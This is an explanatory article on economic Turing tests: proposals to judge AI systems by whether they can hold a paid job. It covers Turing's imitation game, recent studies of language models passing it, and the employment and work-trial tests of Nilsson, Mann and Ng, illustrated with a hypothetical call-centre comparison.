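# Economic Turing tests: judging artificial general intelligence by whether it can hold a paid job

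## The Turing test and the case for testing work instead

An economic Turing test judges an artificial intelligence (AI) system by whether it can do a paid job well enough that an employer would keep it on. In the strictest versions, the employer does not know that the worker is a machine. Researchers and company founders have proposed such tests as a way to recognise artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. The name and part of the idea come from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 described a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Some language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text, can now pass for a person in short conversations. People disagree as much as before about whether this makes them intelligent, which is much of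 the reason for testing paid work instead.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He offers this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considers too meaningless to discuss. In most later versions, a machine and a human both claim to be human, and the interrogator has to decide which one is.

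Contestants in the Turing test reply by typing, so that the interrogator judges their intellectual abilities and not their looks or voice. Turing thought that typed questions and answers could also cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Passing the test is meaningful because the questions can range so widely. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, summarise the argument that if people cannot tell the human from the machine, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

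Turing conceded that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, because a machine could lose by thinking in a way that does not resemble human thinking. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it would not matter if a machine played well anyway. So by his own account, failing the game does little to show that a machine cannot think.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) argues that the common reading of these figures as the pass mark is mistaken. Turing's text supports this, because his question compares the interrogator's errors with those made in the game between a man and a woman, without setting a time limit.

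Players in Turing's game may boast of their abilities as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". When Turing's imaginary interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the player declines, saying that he never could write poetry. That answer is acceptable in the game, but a copywriter who gave it to an employer would soon lose the job.

### The Loebner contest

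The first regular attempt to stage something like Turing's game was the Loebner Prize, which began on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) recounts that the organisers recruited the judges through a newspaper job advertisement that required little beyond typing ability. Ten judges talked to ten agents, six of which were computer programs, according to Shieber. *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (The Computer Museum, 1992) reports that Joseph Weintraub's program PC Therapist scored highest for humanlike qualities.

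The restriction in that title was serious. Education Week (1993) described an early contest in which each terminal had a set subject, such as cooking, custom cars or bad marriages. Judges had to keep to it, and referees walked round the room to enforce this. The rule removed the freedom to ask about anything, which had made Turing's game demanding. Several judges in 1992 took a program for a person, but Discover (1992), after interviewing Weintraub's program, told its readers not to believe that computers were close to human intelligence. Shieber concluded that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

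The prize ran until 2019, with conversations lasting 5 to 25 minutes depending on the year. No program ever won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in the three-player game. For a long time, machines fooled judges occasionally, but none did so reliably.

### Language models play the game

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists, ran the three-party game as a controlled experiment. They first released the results in 2025 and published the final version in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For five minutes, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with one human and one machine at the same time, then judged which one was human. If interrogators guessed at random, the machine would win 50 per cent of the time.

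The study mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. In the minimal version, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some recent news and other context. The "persona" version also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA was a check on the interrogators, because if they could not spot even a simple chatbot, a pass by the other models would not be evidence that those models seemed human.

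In a later experiment on Prolific, every game lasted 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn. The percentages below are the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine over the real person.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
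| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73 per cent of its games. This is a stronger result than indistinguishability, because interrogators picked the model as the human more often than they picked the real person. With minimal instructions, the same model won 36 per cent overall. Jones and Bergen do not think this dependence on the persona invalidates the pass, since every program needs some instructions, but they take it to mean that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would seem human.

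Tripling the time helped the interrogators only a little, if at all. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific participants was nine points lower in the long games than in the short ones, but with about 150 games in each group, the gap could be due to chance. The drop in win rate from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is even weaker evidence about the effect of time, because the model and the game length both changed.

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result. They removed the time limit and put the players in supervised rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. The researchers also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the machine failed badly by Turing's own comparison. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the figures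 for the two games, but the abstract and statistics support the reading given here.)

The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Their data give this limited support, since the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The choice of model and instructions seems a likelier explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it to use formal language, write at most two sentences and often make grammatical errors, which would be an unusual way for a student to chat. The comparison supports a narrower claim than either headline, which is that some models, given a well-chosen character to play, beat ordinary people at seeming human to strangers for up to a quarter of an hour.

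### What a pass in chat leaves out

Much of the dissatisfaction with this result stems from how the interrogators behaved. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, asking about the other person's day or occupation. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent. When explaining their verdicts, they most often cited style, and one interrogator wrote "they had a typo".

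Mistakes could help a machine pass. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had earlier run a simpler version in which each interrogator talked to a single partner. They instructed GPT-4 to make occasional spelling errors, and spelling and grammar errors were among the top reasons interrogators gave for a verdict of "human". Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, and judged actual people to be human only 67 per cent of the time. Seeming ignorant could also help, since interrogators in the three-party games tended to be right when they chose a player as the human because that player did *not* know something. A machine therefore has to hide part of what it can do, which is a strange requirement for a test of ability.

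Jones and Bergen reply that tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than the actual person it is compared with. This is a fair answer to the charge that the judges were merely gullible, but it doesn't establish what the machine was better at. On that point the researchers largely agree with their critics. They suggest that the game measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human. In UC San Diego's public account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen remarks that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

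The tests were also short. The typical five-minute game contained eight messages of at most 300 characters each, and the 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages per conversation. Such exchanges can't show whether a machine could keep track of a project for three weeks, notice errors in earlier figures, or produce something another person could use. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting one or several hours remain to be done. They describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed, and conclude that present systems could take over the parts of paid roles that consist of brief conversation. Most jobs include some brief conversation but also a lot of other work.

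Like the Turing test, a work test checks whether a machine can take a person's place, but in a job instead of a conversation. It relies entirely on practical demonstrations. A single job tests a narrower range of abilities, because an interrogator can move from chess to poetry in a minute, while a month of bookkeeping shows mainly that the machine can keep books. Anyone who wants to infer *general* intelligence from job performance has to specify which jobs the machine must do and how many.

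### The terms of the argument

A job test, in the broad sense, is any test that judges an AI by how well it does work that people are paid to do. The AI being tested will usually be an agent, which is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages and running programs, without a person directing each step. A chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next is poorly suited to most jobs, however good its answers are.

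A task is one piece of work, and an occupation is the set of tasks an employer hires a person to do. Reconciling a bank statement is a task, but a bookkeeper also chases missing receipts, explains the accounts to the owner and notices when a supplier has billed twice. An AI may do most of these tasks well individually and still be unable to hold the job.

Capability is what a system could do if somebody used it, and deployment is its actual use by employers. A firm may leave a capable system unused because of the law, the cost or habit, while another may install one that does the work badly. Counting the jobs that machines have taken over therefore does not test which jobs they could do.

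The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not repeat the definition. The wording has also mattered commercially. Temtsin and colleagues point to a dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI over the meaning of AGI in a contract worth 13 billion dollars.

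The definition is clear that performance at work is the evidence that counts, but it is incomplete as a test because it does not specify how to count "most" work, who judges whether a machine has outperformed a person, or how long the trial should last. Four proposals fill in some of these gaps in different ways. They come from Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI ventures; and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind.

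| Author | Year | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | 2005 | Perform human jobs acceptably; the larger the fraction of jobs, the greater the progress |
| Mann | 2025 | Work under contract for a month or more and be the worker whom the manager then chooses to hire |
| Ng | 2026 | Carry out an undisclosed work assignment of several days as well as a skilled human |
| Suleyman | 2023 | Turn $100,000 into $1 million |

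## The employment test: could machines do the jobs people are paid for?

Nils Nilsson had worked in AI for more than forty years when he proposed judging machines by whether they could do people's jobs. He had already written about how AI would affect work in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984). His proposal appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2005, under the title *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* In the same issue, Cohen (2005) observed in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that critics of Turing's test, oddly, tended to want an even harder one, as Nilsson's certainly was.

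### What Nilsson proposed

Nilsson assumes that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things that people do, including their jobs. He therefore suggests replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, reproduces his definition, under which AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" to pass. He measures progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. If machines can do 300 of the 1,500 jobs on a list, progress is 20 per cent.

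Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). His sample of 22 includes receptionist, paralegal, financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. About half of the 22 require a body, so a language model without a robot to control could not do them.

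Nilsson deliberately included every kind of paid work, from unskilled labour to management, as he confirms in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). But the same book describes the goal of AI as building machines that can do most of what people do, specifically the things "thought to require 'intelligence'". He doesn't say whether carrying shingles up a ladder is one of them. Anyone who thinks it isn't could drop the physical jobs from the list, and the same language model would then score much higher.

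Nilsson requires machines only to do jobs "acceptably", a lower standard than that of OpenAI's charter, which requires them to outperform people. A machine that proofreads only as well as a mediocre human could pass, since employers keep many mediocre proofreaders. Nilsson leaves open who decides what is acceptable, and whether a job that employs a million people should count for more than one that employs a thousand.

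He expected some colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that "humans do all of those things". This is a good answer to anyone who claims human-level AI for a machine that can do only a few of those jobs. Which humans he means is less clear, because no single person does all of them.

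Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected the goal. According to Nilsson, they argued that AI need not imitate people, just as aeroplanes need not imitate birds, and that "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson replied that employers will want cheaper labour however many people there are, and that scientists will want to build working models of the brain to understand it. Employers' demand for cheaper labour explains why companies would try to build machines that pass the employment test, but not why passing it would show human-level intelligence.

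### Why capability counts

Later in the same article, Nilsson decided that it was enough to test "whether or not we have the capability to automate" the jobs, and rejected counting the jobs that machines have already taken over. He reasoned that many of today's jobs will disappear, as the making of buggy whips did. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, points this out in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013).

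Drivers stopped buying carriage whips when cars replaced horse-drawn carriages. If no machine had taken over the whip-maker's job by then, nobody would have a reason to build one afterwards, and whip-making would forever count as a failure in a tally of automated jobs. Updating the list of jobs every year would cause a different problem. Suppose machines take over 60 jobs out of 100, and the people who did them move into 60 new ones that machines don't yet do. Machines would then do none of the jobs on the new list, despite their great progress. Testing whether machines could do the jobs on a fixed list avoids both problems.

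Society might also never hand some jobs over to machines. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, separates what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. He expects that AI will one day be able to do most of a physician's tasks, but that ethical objections or social pressure may still prevent it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly advises "Think feasibility, not adoption", and ignores any part of a task for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. Being human may also be an advantage in some of a marriage counsellor's work, if clients simply want to talk to a person.

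The amendment makes the test fairer but harder to settle. Anyone can check whether hotels still employ receptionists, but finding out whether a machine *could* replace them requires a trial that somebody has to design, pay for and judge. By 2010, Nilsson had gone further, writing of "knowing how to build" machines that do what people are now paid to do. A sceptic could not check that knowledge until somebody built such a machine.

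### A thousand separate programs

Suppose engineers write a separate program for every job on the list. One proofreads, another controls a dishwashing robot, and each can do only its own job. Taken literally, Nilsson's definition would let this collection pass, because it refers to "programs" and "machines" in the plural and counts only the jobs they can do.

Nilsson didn't want anyone to build such a collection. In the abstract of his article, he argues instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes this passage and adopts it as the goal of AGI research. But Nilsson recommends such systems as a way to achieve automation, and his definition of the test doesn't include them. In his 2008 lecture, he asked whether some combination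 of game playing, speech recognition, expert judgement and similar skills would add up to human-level AI, and his slides left the question open.

Requiring a single machine to do all the jobs wouldn't help. The same slides quote Turing as observing that one universal computer can do the work of any number of special ones, provided that somebody writes the programs. The engineers could put all their programs on one computer and add another program to choose between them, but the resulting machine would be no more intelligent than the collection was.

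The important difference is that when someone invents a new job, engineers have to write another program for the system imagined here, whereas an educable system could learn the job as a trainee does. Muehlhauser describes a "Kludge AI" made by joining together the best narrow programs available. He denies that it has general intelligence, because it couldn't necessarily solve an arbitrary problem in an arbitrary setting, or apply what it learned in one field to another. His Kludge AI is weaker than the system imagined here, since it is bad at most tasks, but the same reason applies to both.

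Adams and colleagues require an AGI to take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. They give the example of Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Moving its technology into insurance or call-centre work would take substantial reprogramming, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person facing a new kind of task.

Nilsson had included a similar requirement in an earlier challenge. In 1996, he recalls in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, he asked researchers to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. People there could give it any task that seemed reasonable for its sensors and limbs, and could teach it by instruction and training. The robot had to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought its builders couldn't anticipate every request, so the robot would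 have to plan and learn. This challenge covers far less work than the employment test but tests generality better. A tester could combine the two by choosing the jobs only after the builders had finished, and by teaching the machine only as one would teach a human trainee.

Every real job brings surprises, and a program that coped with them would already be fairly general, which is a reason to doubt that the thousand programs are possible. But AI researchers have misjudged before how general a program must be to do a task. Muehlhauser quotes a 1958 paper by Allen Newell and colleagues, who thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Chess programs later beat the best players without being able to do much else. He adds that Google's self-driving car relied on what he calls "cheats", such as very precise road maps that engineers had made in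 advance. Jobs are broader than chess, but some of them may have similar shortcuts.

Current language models are closer to what Nilsson wanted than the thousand programs are, because a single model can attempt many kinds of desk work from written instructions. This doesn't show whether such a model can also learn a job over several months, as a new employee would.

### Which human?

Nilsson's reply to his colleagues compares the machine with the whole working population. Someone who has held 15 different jobs has had an unusually varied career, but has done only 1 per cent of the jobs on a list of 1,500. A machine that could do 150 of them would be more versatile than anyone alive, yet it would score only 10 per cent on Nilsson's measure.

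To make the employment test more precise, Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and having the machine take a vocational exam for each one. For truck driving, this could be the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. He admitted that this was a bit "unfair", because he doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

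He defended it by arguing that many unusually skilled people could pass all or nearly all of the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. An AGI would have near-perfect memory, think faster and need no sleep, so it could presumably do the same training much more quickly. This defence changes the comparison from what a person can do to what a person could learn. The change is sensible and fits Nilsson's preference for educable systems. Most people can do only a handful of jobs but could learn many others, while each of the thousand programs cannot learn a second. The tester would still have to decide how much training to allow, and a lifetime for each job is generous.

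In *Beyond the Turing Test* (2023), an essay about whether an AI can "hold down a job", the software engineer Steve Newman would compare a machine doing a given job with the people who currently do it. They are usually better at it than the average person, because people tend to choose work they are good at and then improve with practice. A machine that draws only as well as the average adult, for example, would be no use as an illustrator.

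AI Impacts points out that "human-level" can mean matching a person at any cost, or only at the cost of hiring one. Nilsson's definition doesn't mention cost, so an AI receptionist that cost a million dollars a year to run could meet his standard, even though a hotel would choose to hire a person for far less.

### Exams and household tests

Vocational exams are a practical choice because many already exist, but they were designed for people. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that designers of human tests assume everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a child from a traffic cone, because any person taking the test can do that.

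Newman cites a claim that GPT-4 did better than 90 per cent of the people who sit the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. But he found that the model still made up facts, contradicted itself and failed to learn from its mistakes. Under Muehlhauser's scheme, GPT-4 could have counted as able to do a lawyer's job, though a law firm would have had good reason to doubt that it was.

Muehlhauser discusses two other practical tests, neither of which involves an employer who depends on the result. He guesses that both are easier than the employment test. The coffee test is based on a 2007 prediction by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and his colleagues turned this into a possible test for AGI, in which the robot has to find the coffee and work out how to use the machine. The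 Foresight Institute treats making coffee as a special case of Nilsson's test, since a housekeeper would have to do it along with much else. Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test, which requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do, and get a degree. This is closer to a vocational exam, although it takes years and requires attending classes.

### Two jobs in detail

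In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to replace the Turing test by describing two jobs in great detail. He argued that most other occupations would have done just as well, because they are just as complex and subtle.

Brooks's first worker is a robot that cares for an elderly man, also called Rodney, in his own home for ten or twenty years. It has to recognise his relatives, including a grandchild who grows from a baby into a college graduate, and change how it treats them. As Rodney begins to lose words, the robot has to work out what he means from what it knows about him. When he is frail and unsteady, it has to lift him out of bed without hurting him. Brooks imagines the robot noticing one morning that Rodney's pyjamas are wet, and Rodney asking it not to tell his children or his doctor. The robot then has to decide whether to respect his privacy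 or do what may be better for him, and be able to explain its decision.

The other worker is a planning program without a body, which a hospital asks to design a dialysis ward. Brooks specifies that this is the first such ward in history, so the program has no existing design to copy. It has to anticipate, without being told, that visitors will get bored in the waiting room and that bad traffic will make several patients late on the same day. It then has to defend the important parts of its design when managers try to save money and insurers ask about risks.

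These examples show, better than a job title does, that holding a job can be harder than passing an exam because much of the work is noticing what nobody has mentioned. Because the ward is novel, a program that has only learned from old designs would also fail, much as a robot with a fixed set of routines would fail Nilsson's office challenge. But Brooks describes two separate agents and doesn't require either to be able to learn the other's job, so two excellent specialists would pass.

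The dialysis ward also raises the question of which human to compare the program with. A reader commented under the essay that people often design new things badly at first and improve them later, so a program that got the ward right at the first attempt would be superintelligent. Brooks wants the program to be as good as a person can be expected to be, so a first design with several mistakes ought to be acceptable.

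Brooks compares success in his two jobs to earning a PhD, which nobody can do by passing a single multiple-choice test. He says people would have to keep challenging the agents and evaluate them over many years. Evaluation that long is probably right for a robot that looks after someone for two decades, but it would make the test nearly useless for tracking progress, because the developers would have replaced the system long before the evaluation ended.

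Newman looks for a quicker test, and defines human-level performance on a task as the level at which employers would stop paying people to do it. He doesn't want to measure this by counting displaced workers, partly because employment figures for a particular task may not exist, and partly because jobs tend to disappear well after the machine is good enough. In a footnote, he adds that a cheap machine could also displace people before it matched their ability, though he expects this in relatively few jobs.

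Newman thinks job interviews don't solve the problem because they leave little time to explain a complicated situation. He borrows an argument from Brooks that when a person performs well at one task, we can reasonably guess what else that person can do, but an AI program may be good at that task and almost nothing else.

Newman prefers trial projects, which some employers already use when hiring people. A test for an AI software engineer would be a programming task that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. The task should depend on background knowledge that an employee picks up over time. Somebody would have to judge whether the program met the requirements and whether other engineers could maintain it, so the result would rarely be a clear pass or fail. Newman couldn't see how to design a self-contained project for jobs that involve a lot of contact with colleagues or customers.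 This is a serious gap, since Nilsson's list includes receptionists, shop assistants and marriage counsellors. To test a machine in those jobs, an employer would have to let it work with real people for a while.

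## Tests by hiring or by a supervised work trial

Some employers give new workers a trial period before offering them a permanent job. Ben Mann's economic Turing test uses such a trial to judge a machine, so it can cover receptionists and shop assistants, for whom Newman couldn't design a self-contained project. Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test is closer to Newman's trial projects, because a judge designs the work.

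### Mann's trial period

Mann talked about "economic Turing tests" on the podcast No Priors in June 2025, according to the episode description (*Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?*, No Priors, 2025). He gave a fuller definition a month later on Lenny's Podcast. In his example, an employer contracts an agent "for a month or three months on a particular job" (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025, machine-made transcript). If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and "it turns out to be a machine rather than a person", the machine has passed the test for that role. Mann added that he hadn't come up with the idea, but didn't say who had.

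This remark comes from an interview and leaves much of the protocol unspecified. The words "turns out" imply that the employer doesn't know during the trial whether the worker is a machine. Mann mentions no human candidate working alongside the machine, so the employer presumably compares it with whoever else they could hire. He doesn't mention pay either. An employer might accept much worse work at a tenth of the normal wage, so a fair trial would have to fix the wage beforehand.

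Mann presents this as a test for "transformative AI", a term he prefers to "AGI", which he finds loaded. He means AI that visibly changes society and the economy. One role isn't enough for that, and his rough threshold is half of all paid work, weighted by money. According to *lessons from ben mann*, Buteau's notes on Mann's interviews, Mann also suggested that sustained world economic growth above about 10 per cent a year could be another sign. Yet the podcast's page for the episode, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* (Lenny's Podcast), advertises the test as a way of "knowing when we've achieved AGI". People who know the test only from such summaries may credit Mann with a claim about intelligence that he avoided.

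Like Nilsson, Mann tests for capability rather than deployment. He thinks institutions change slowly, so the large economic effects would come some time after machines become able to pass. He intends the test as an early sign of those effects.

Mann wants a harder test partly because, by his estimate, AI systems get nearly full marks on each new benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) within six to twelve months. His trial is far shorter than the years of evaluation that Brooks wanted, but it may still be too slow to keep up with developers. In the same interview, Mann says that new models now come out "every month or three months". If the developer updated the model during the trial, the manager would be judging two different models as if they were one.

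### Ng's undisclosed assignment

Ng (2026) describes a more controlled test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a New Year's letter to his newsletter readers. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work to do on that computer, with feedback throughout. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls. Ng compares the subject to a remote worker whose computer has no webcam. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

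Ng wants such a test because he thinks companies have turned AGI into a term of hype. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and he complains that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually mean something much easier. He has seen the hype mislead school students, who avoid certain subjects because they expect AI to make them pointless, and chief executives, who plan projects around abilities that AI is unlikely to have in a year or two. He would be pleased if every system in a Turing-AGI competition failed, since lower expectations would reduce the risk of an investment bubble.

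He drops Turing's aim of fooling the judge for two reasons. He argues that the Loebner contest showed that a program needed to imitate human typing errors, perhaps more than it needed to be intelligent. Most developers today are also trying to build systems that do useful work, which doesn't require fooling people. In a call centre, for example, a system that imitated typing errors could record a customer's address incorrectly.

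Ng's test, like Turing's, lets the judge ask for anything, whereas benchmark questions are fixed in advance. His examples of benchmarks are GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (a mathematics competition for school students) and SWE-bench (programming problems). Developers adjust their models to published questions, at least indirectly, and each benchmark covers only a narrow part of intelligence. If the judge keeps the assignment secret, developers can't prepare for it specifically and have to build a system that could handle many different assignments.

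Once a system has done an assignment, its developer may know what was in it, so the judge needs a new secret assignment for the next test. Two systems tested six months apart would therefore have done different work, and comparing their scores directly would mean little. Ng's comparison with a human professional helps, because the judge can at least check whether each system matched a skilled person on the same assignment.

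To justify his pass mark, Ng argues that if computers are as intelligent as people, they should be able to work "as well as a human one might hire". By this argument, failing the test is good evidence against a claim of AGI, but passing isn't good evidence for one, because a less general machine might also manage a few days of office work. Ng still hopes the test will give developers who want to claim AGI a clear target. The quoted standard is also lower than his pass mark, since employers hire beginners as well as skilled professionals.

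Ng's definition of AGI is also wider than his test. In February 2026, he gave learning to drive as an example of an intellectual task that AGI should be able to do, according to *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, from the business news site PYMNTS. A judge can't test this in a real car if all the work has to go through a computer, so a system could pass the Turing-AGI test without meeting his definition of AGI.

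| | Mann's economic Turing test | Ng's Turing-AGI test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The manager who contracted the worker | A judge who designs the assignment |
| Length | One to three months | Several days |
| Comparison worker | None named; in practice, anyone else the manager could hire | A skilled professional |
| Is the judge blind? | Yes, by implication, until after the decision | Not specified, though the lack of a webcam would help |
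| Pass mark | The manager decides to hire | The work is as good as the professional's |
| Generality required | One role for each pass | Any work that a judge can set through a computer, but with no stated number of assignments |

### A month in a call centre

Ng's example, the call-centre operator, is a good job for comparing the two tests. Suppose a broadband company needs someone to answer calls about bills and faults. Operators get two days of training in the billing software and the company's rules, one of which lets them refund up to $50 without asking a supervisor. They then take about 40 calls a day.

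Under Ng's test, the machine trains for two days and then takes calls for three, with a supervisor's comments each evening. A professional operator who is new to the company does the same. The judge then compares how many problems each solved and how many refunds were correct. Ng doesn't say who the callers would be. If the callers are actors, the judge can choose the problems, but an actor may not behave like someone who has been without internet for a week. If they are real customers, the company has to let an untested system deal with them, as it would under Mann's test.

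The judge can also plant a difficult call. For example, a woman might ring to say that her father has died and that the company is still sending him bills. The rules let her close the account only if the account holder confirms by phone, and the training didn't cover deaths. A good operator stops the bills and finds a colleague who can override the rule. A machine that insists on speaking to the father fails badly. Mann's manager has to wait for such a call, and none may come during the month.

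However, a longer trial includes things a short one leaves out. On the Monday of the third week, the company cuts the refund limit to $20 but says it will honour promises operators have already made. Later that week, a man rings to ask about the $40 that the operator promised him in week two. The operator has to apply the new limit to new complaints, but also look up the old promise and keep it. A machine might handle the first two weeks perfectly and then go wrong, either by continuing to offer $50 or by refusing the man his $40. Ng's judge could bring the rule change forward to the last day of calls, but couldn't find out in a week whether the machine keeps track of its promises over hundreds of calls.

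Either test could therefore pass a machine that the other fails. A machine that deals well with the bereaved daughter and then mishandles the refunds would pass Ng's test, but Mann's manager would probably not hire it. If another machine solved 75 of every 100 problems and the skilled professional solved 85, Ng's judge would have to fail it, but a manager whose usual operators solve 70 might hire it.

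Preparing for a particular job is also more useful in Mann's trial than in Ng's test. A developer could fairly spend a year adapting a machine to call-centre work before Mann's trial, because a pass only shows that the machine can do that role. According to Buteau, Mann has described adapting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to a telecoms company's documents and terminology. Before Ng's test, the developer wouldn't know whether the judge would choose call-centre work or insurance claims, so that year of preparation might be wasted.

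Luck could affect both results, but it could affect the shorter test's result more. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. In the Lenny's Podcast transcript, Mann advises people to ask Claude up to three more times if it fails at first, because "sometimes they'll figure it out and sometimes they won't". This is useful advice for a programmer, who can throw away the failed attempts, but the machine gets only one attempt at helping a caller with a wrong bill. A machine that does well for three days might do noticeably worse if the judge repeated the test.

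### Can an assignment be new?

*The Batch*, a post named after Ng's newsletter on the forum of his education company, DeepLearning.AI, questions whether secrecy can do what Ng wants. The author argues that, to grade the results, a judge must build the assignment from familiar subjects, tools and ways of reasoning, which are already in language models' training data. Even a call-centre program invented for the test would have menus and procedures much like those of existing ones. A model might then pass by recombining patterns from its training data, without learning anything during the test as a person would. The author accepts that such a machine would be extremely valuable, but doubts that its success would prove human-like learning.

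Much of this also applies to human professionals. An experienced operator gets through her first day in a new job partly by recognising software and complaints from previous jobs, and nobody takes this as a sign that she can't learn. The assignment in Ng's test can resemble earlier work as long as the developers couldn't have specifically prepared for it, and keeping it secret ensures that.

The objection is stronger against the pass mark. Ng includes training and feedback in the test but scores only the quality of the work, so a machine that already knew how to run a call centre could pass without improving. To test for learning, a judge could invent a rule that contradicts normal practice, such as giving refunds only to customers who have complained twice, and count the machine's mistakes each day. If the machine were learning from the supervisor's corrections, it should make fewer mistakes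 over time.

### One job and the next

Someone who learns call-centre work in a week could probably learn to take hotel bookings too, but as Newman warned, nobody can safely assume this of a machine. Mann's test avoids this assumption by counting each pass only for the role tested, so a manager has to run a new trial for every role.

Ng wants to measure generality, so the problem is more serious for him. Suppose a machine can do 60 per cent of the assignments that judges might set. It has a 60 per cent chance of passing one chosen at random, but only about an 8 per cent chance of passing five in a row. Passing one secret assignment is therefore weak evidence of generality. The machine would have to pass several, and Ng doesn't say how many. Real judges also wouldn't choose at random. They would tend to set work they can explain in a day or two and grade by the end of the week, and a developer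 could guess much of it in advance.

### Mistakes that a month doesn't show

*Beyond the Turing Test* observes that hiring processes are notoriously bad at identifying good workers, even though people have had centuries of practice. Watching someone do the job for a month is surely better than an interview, but it mainly reveals what happens often.

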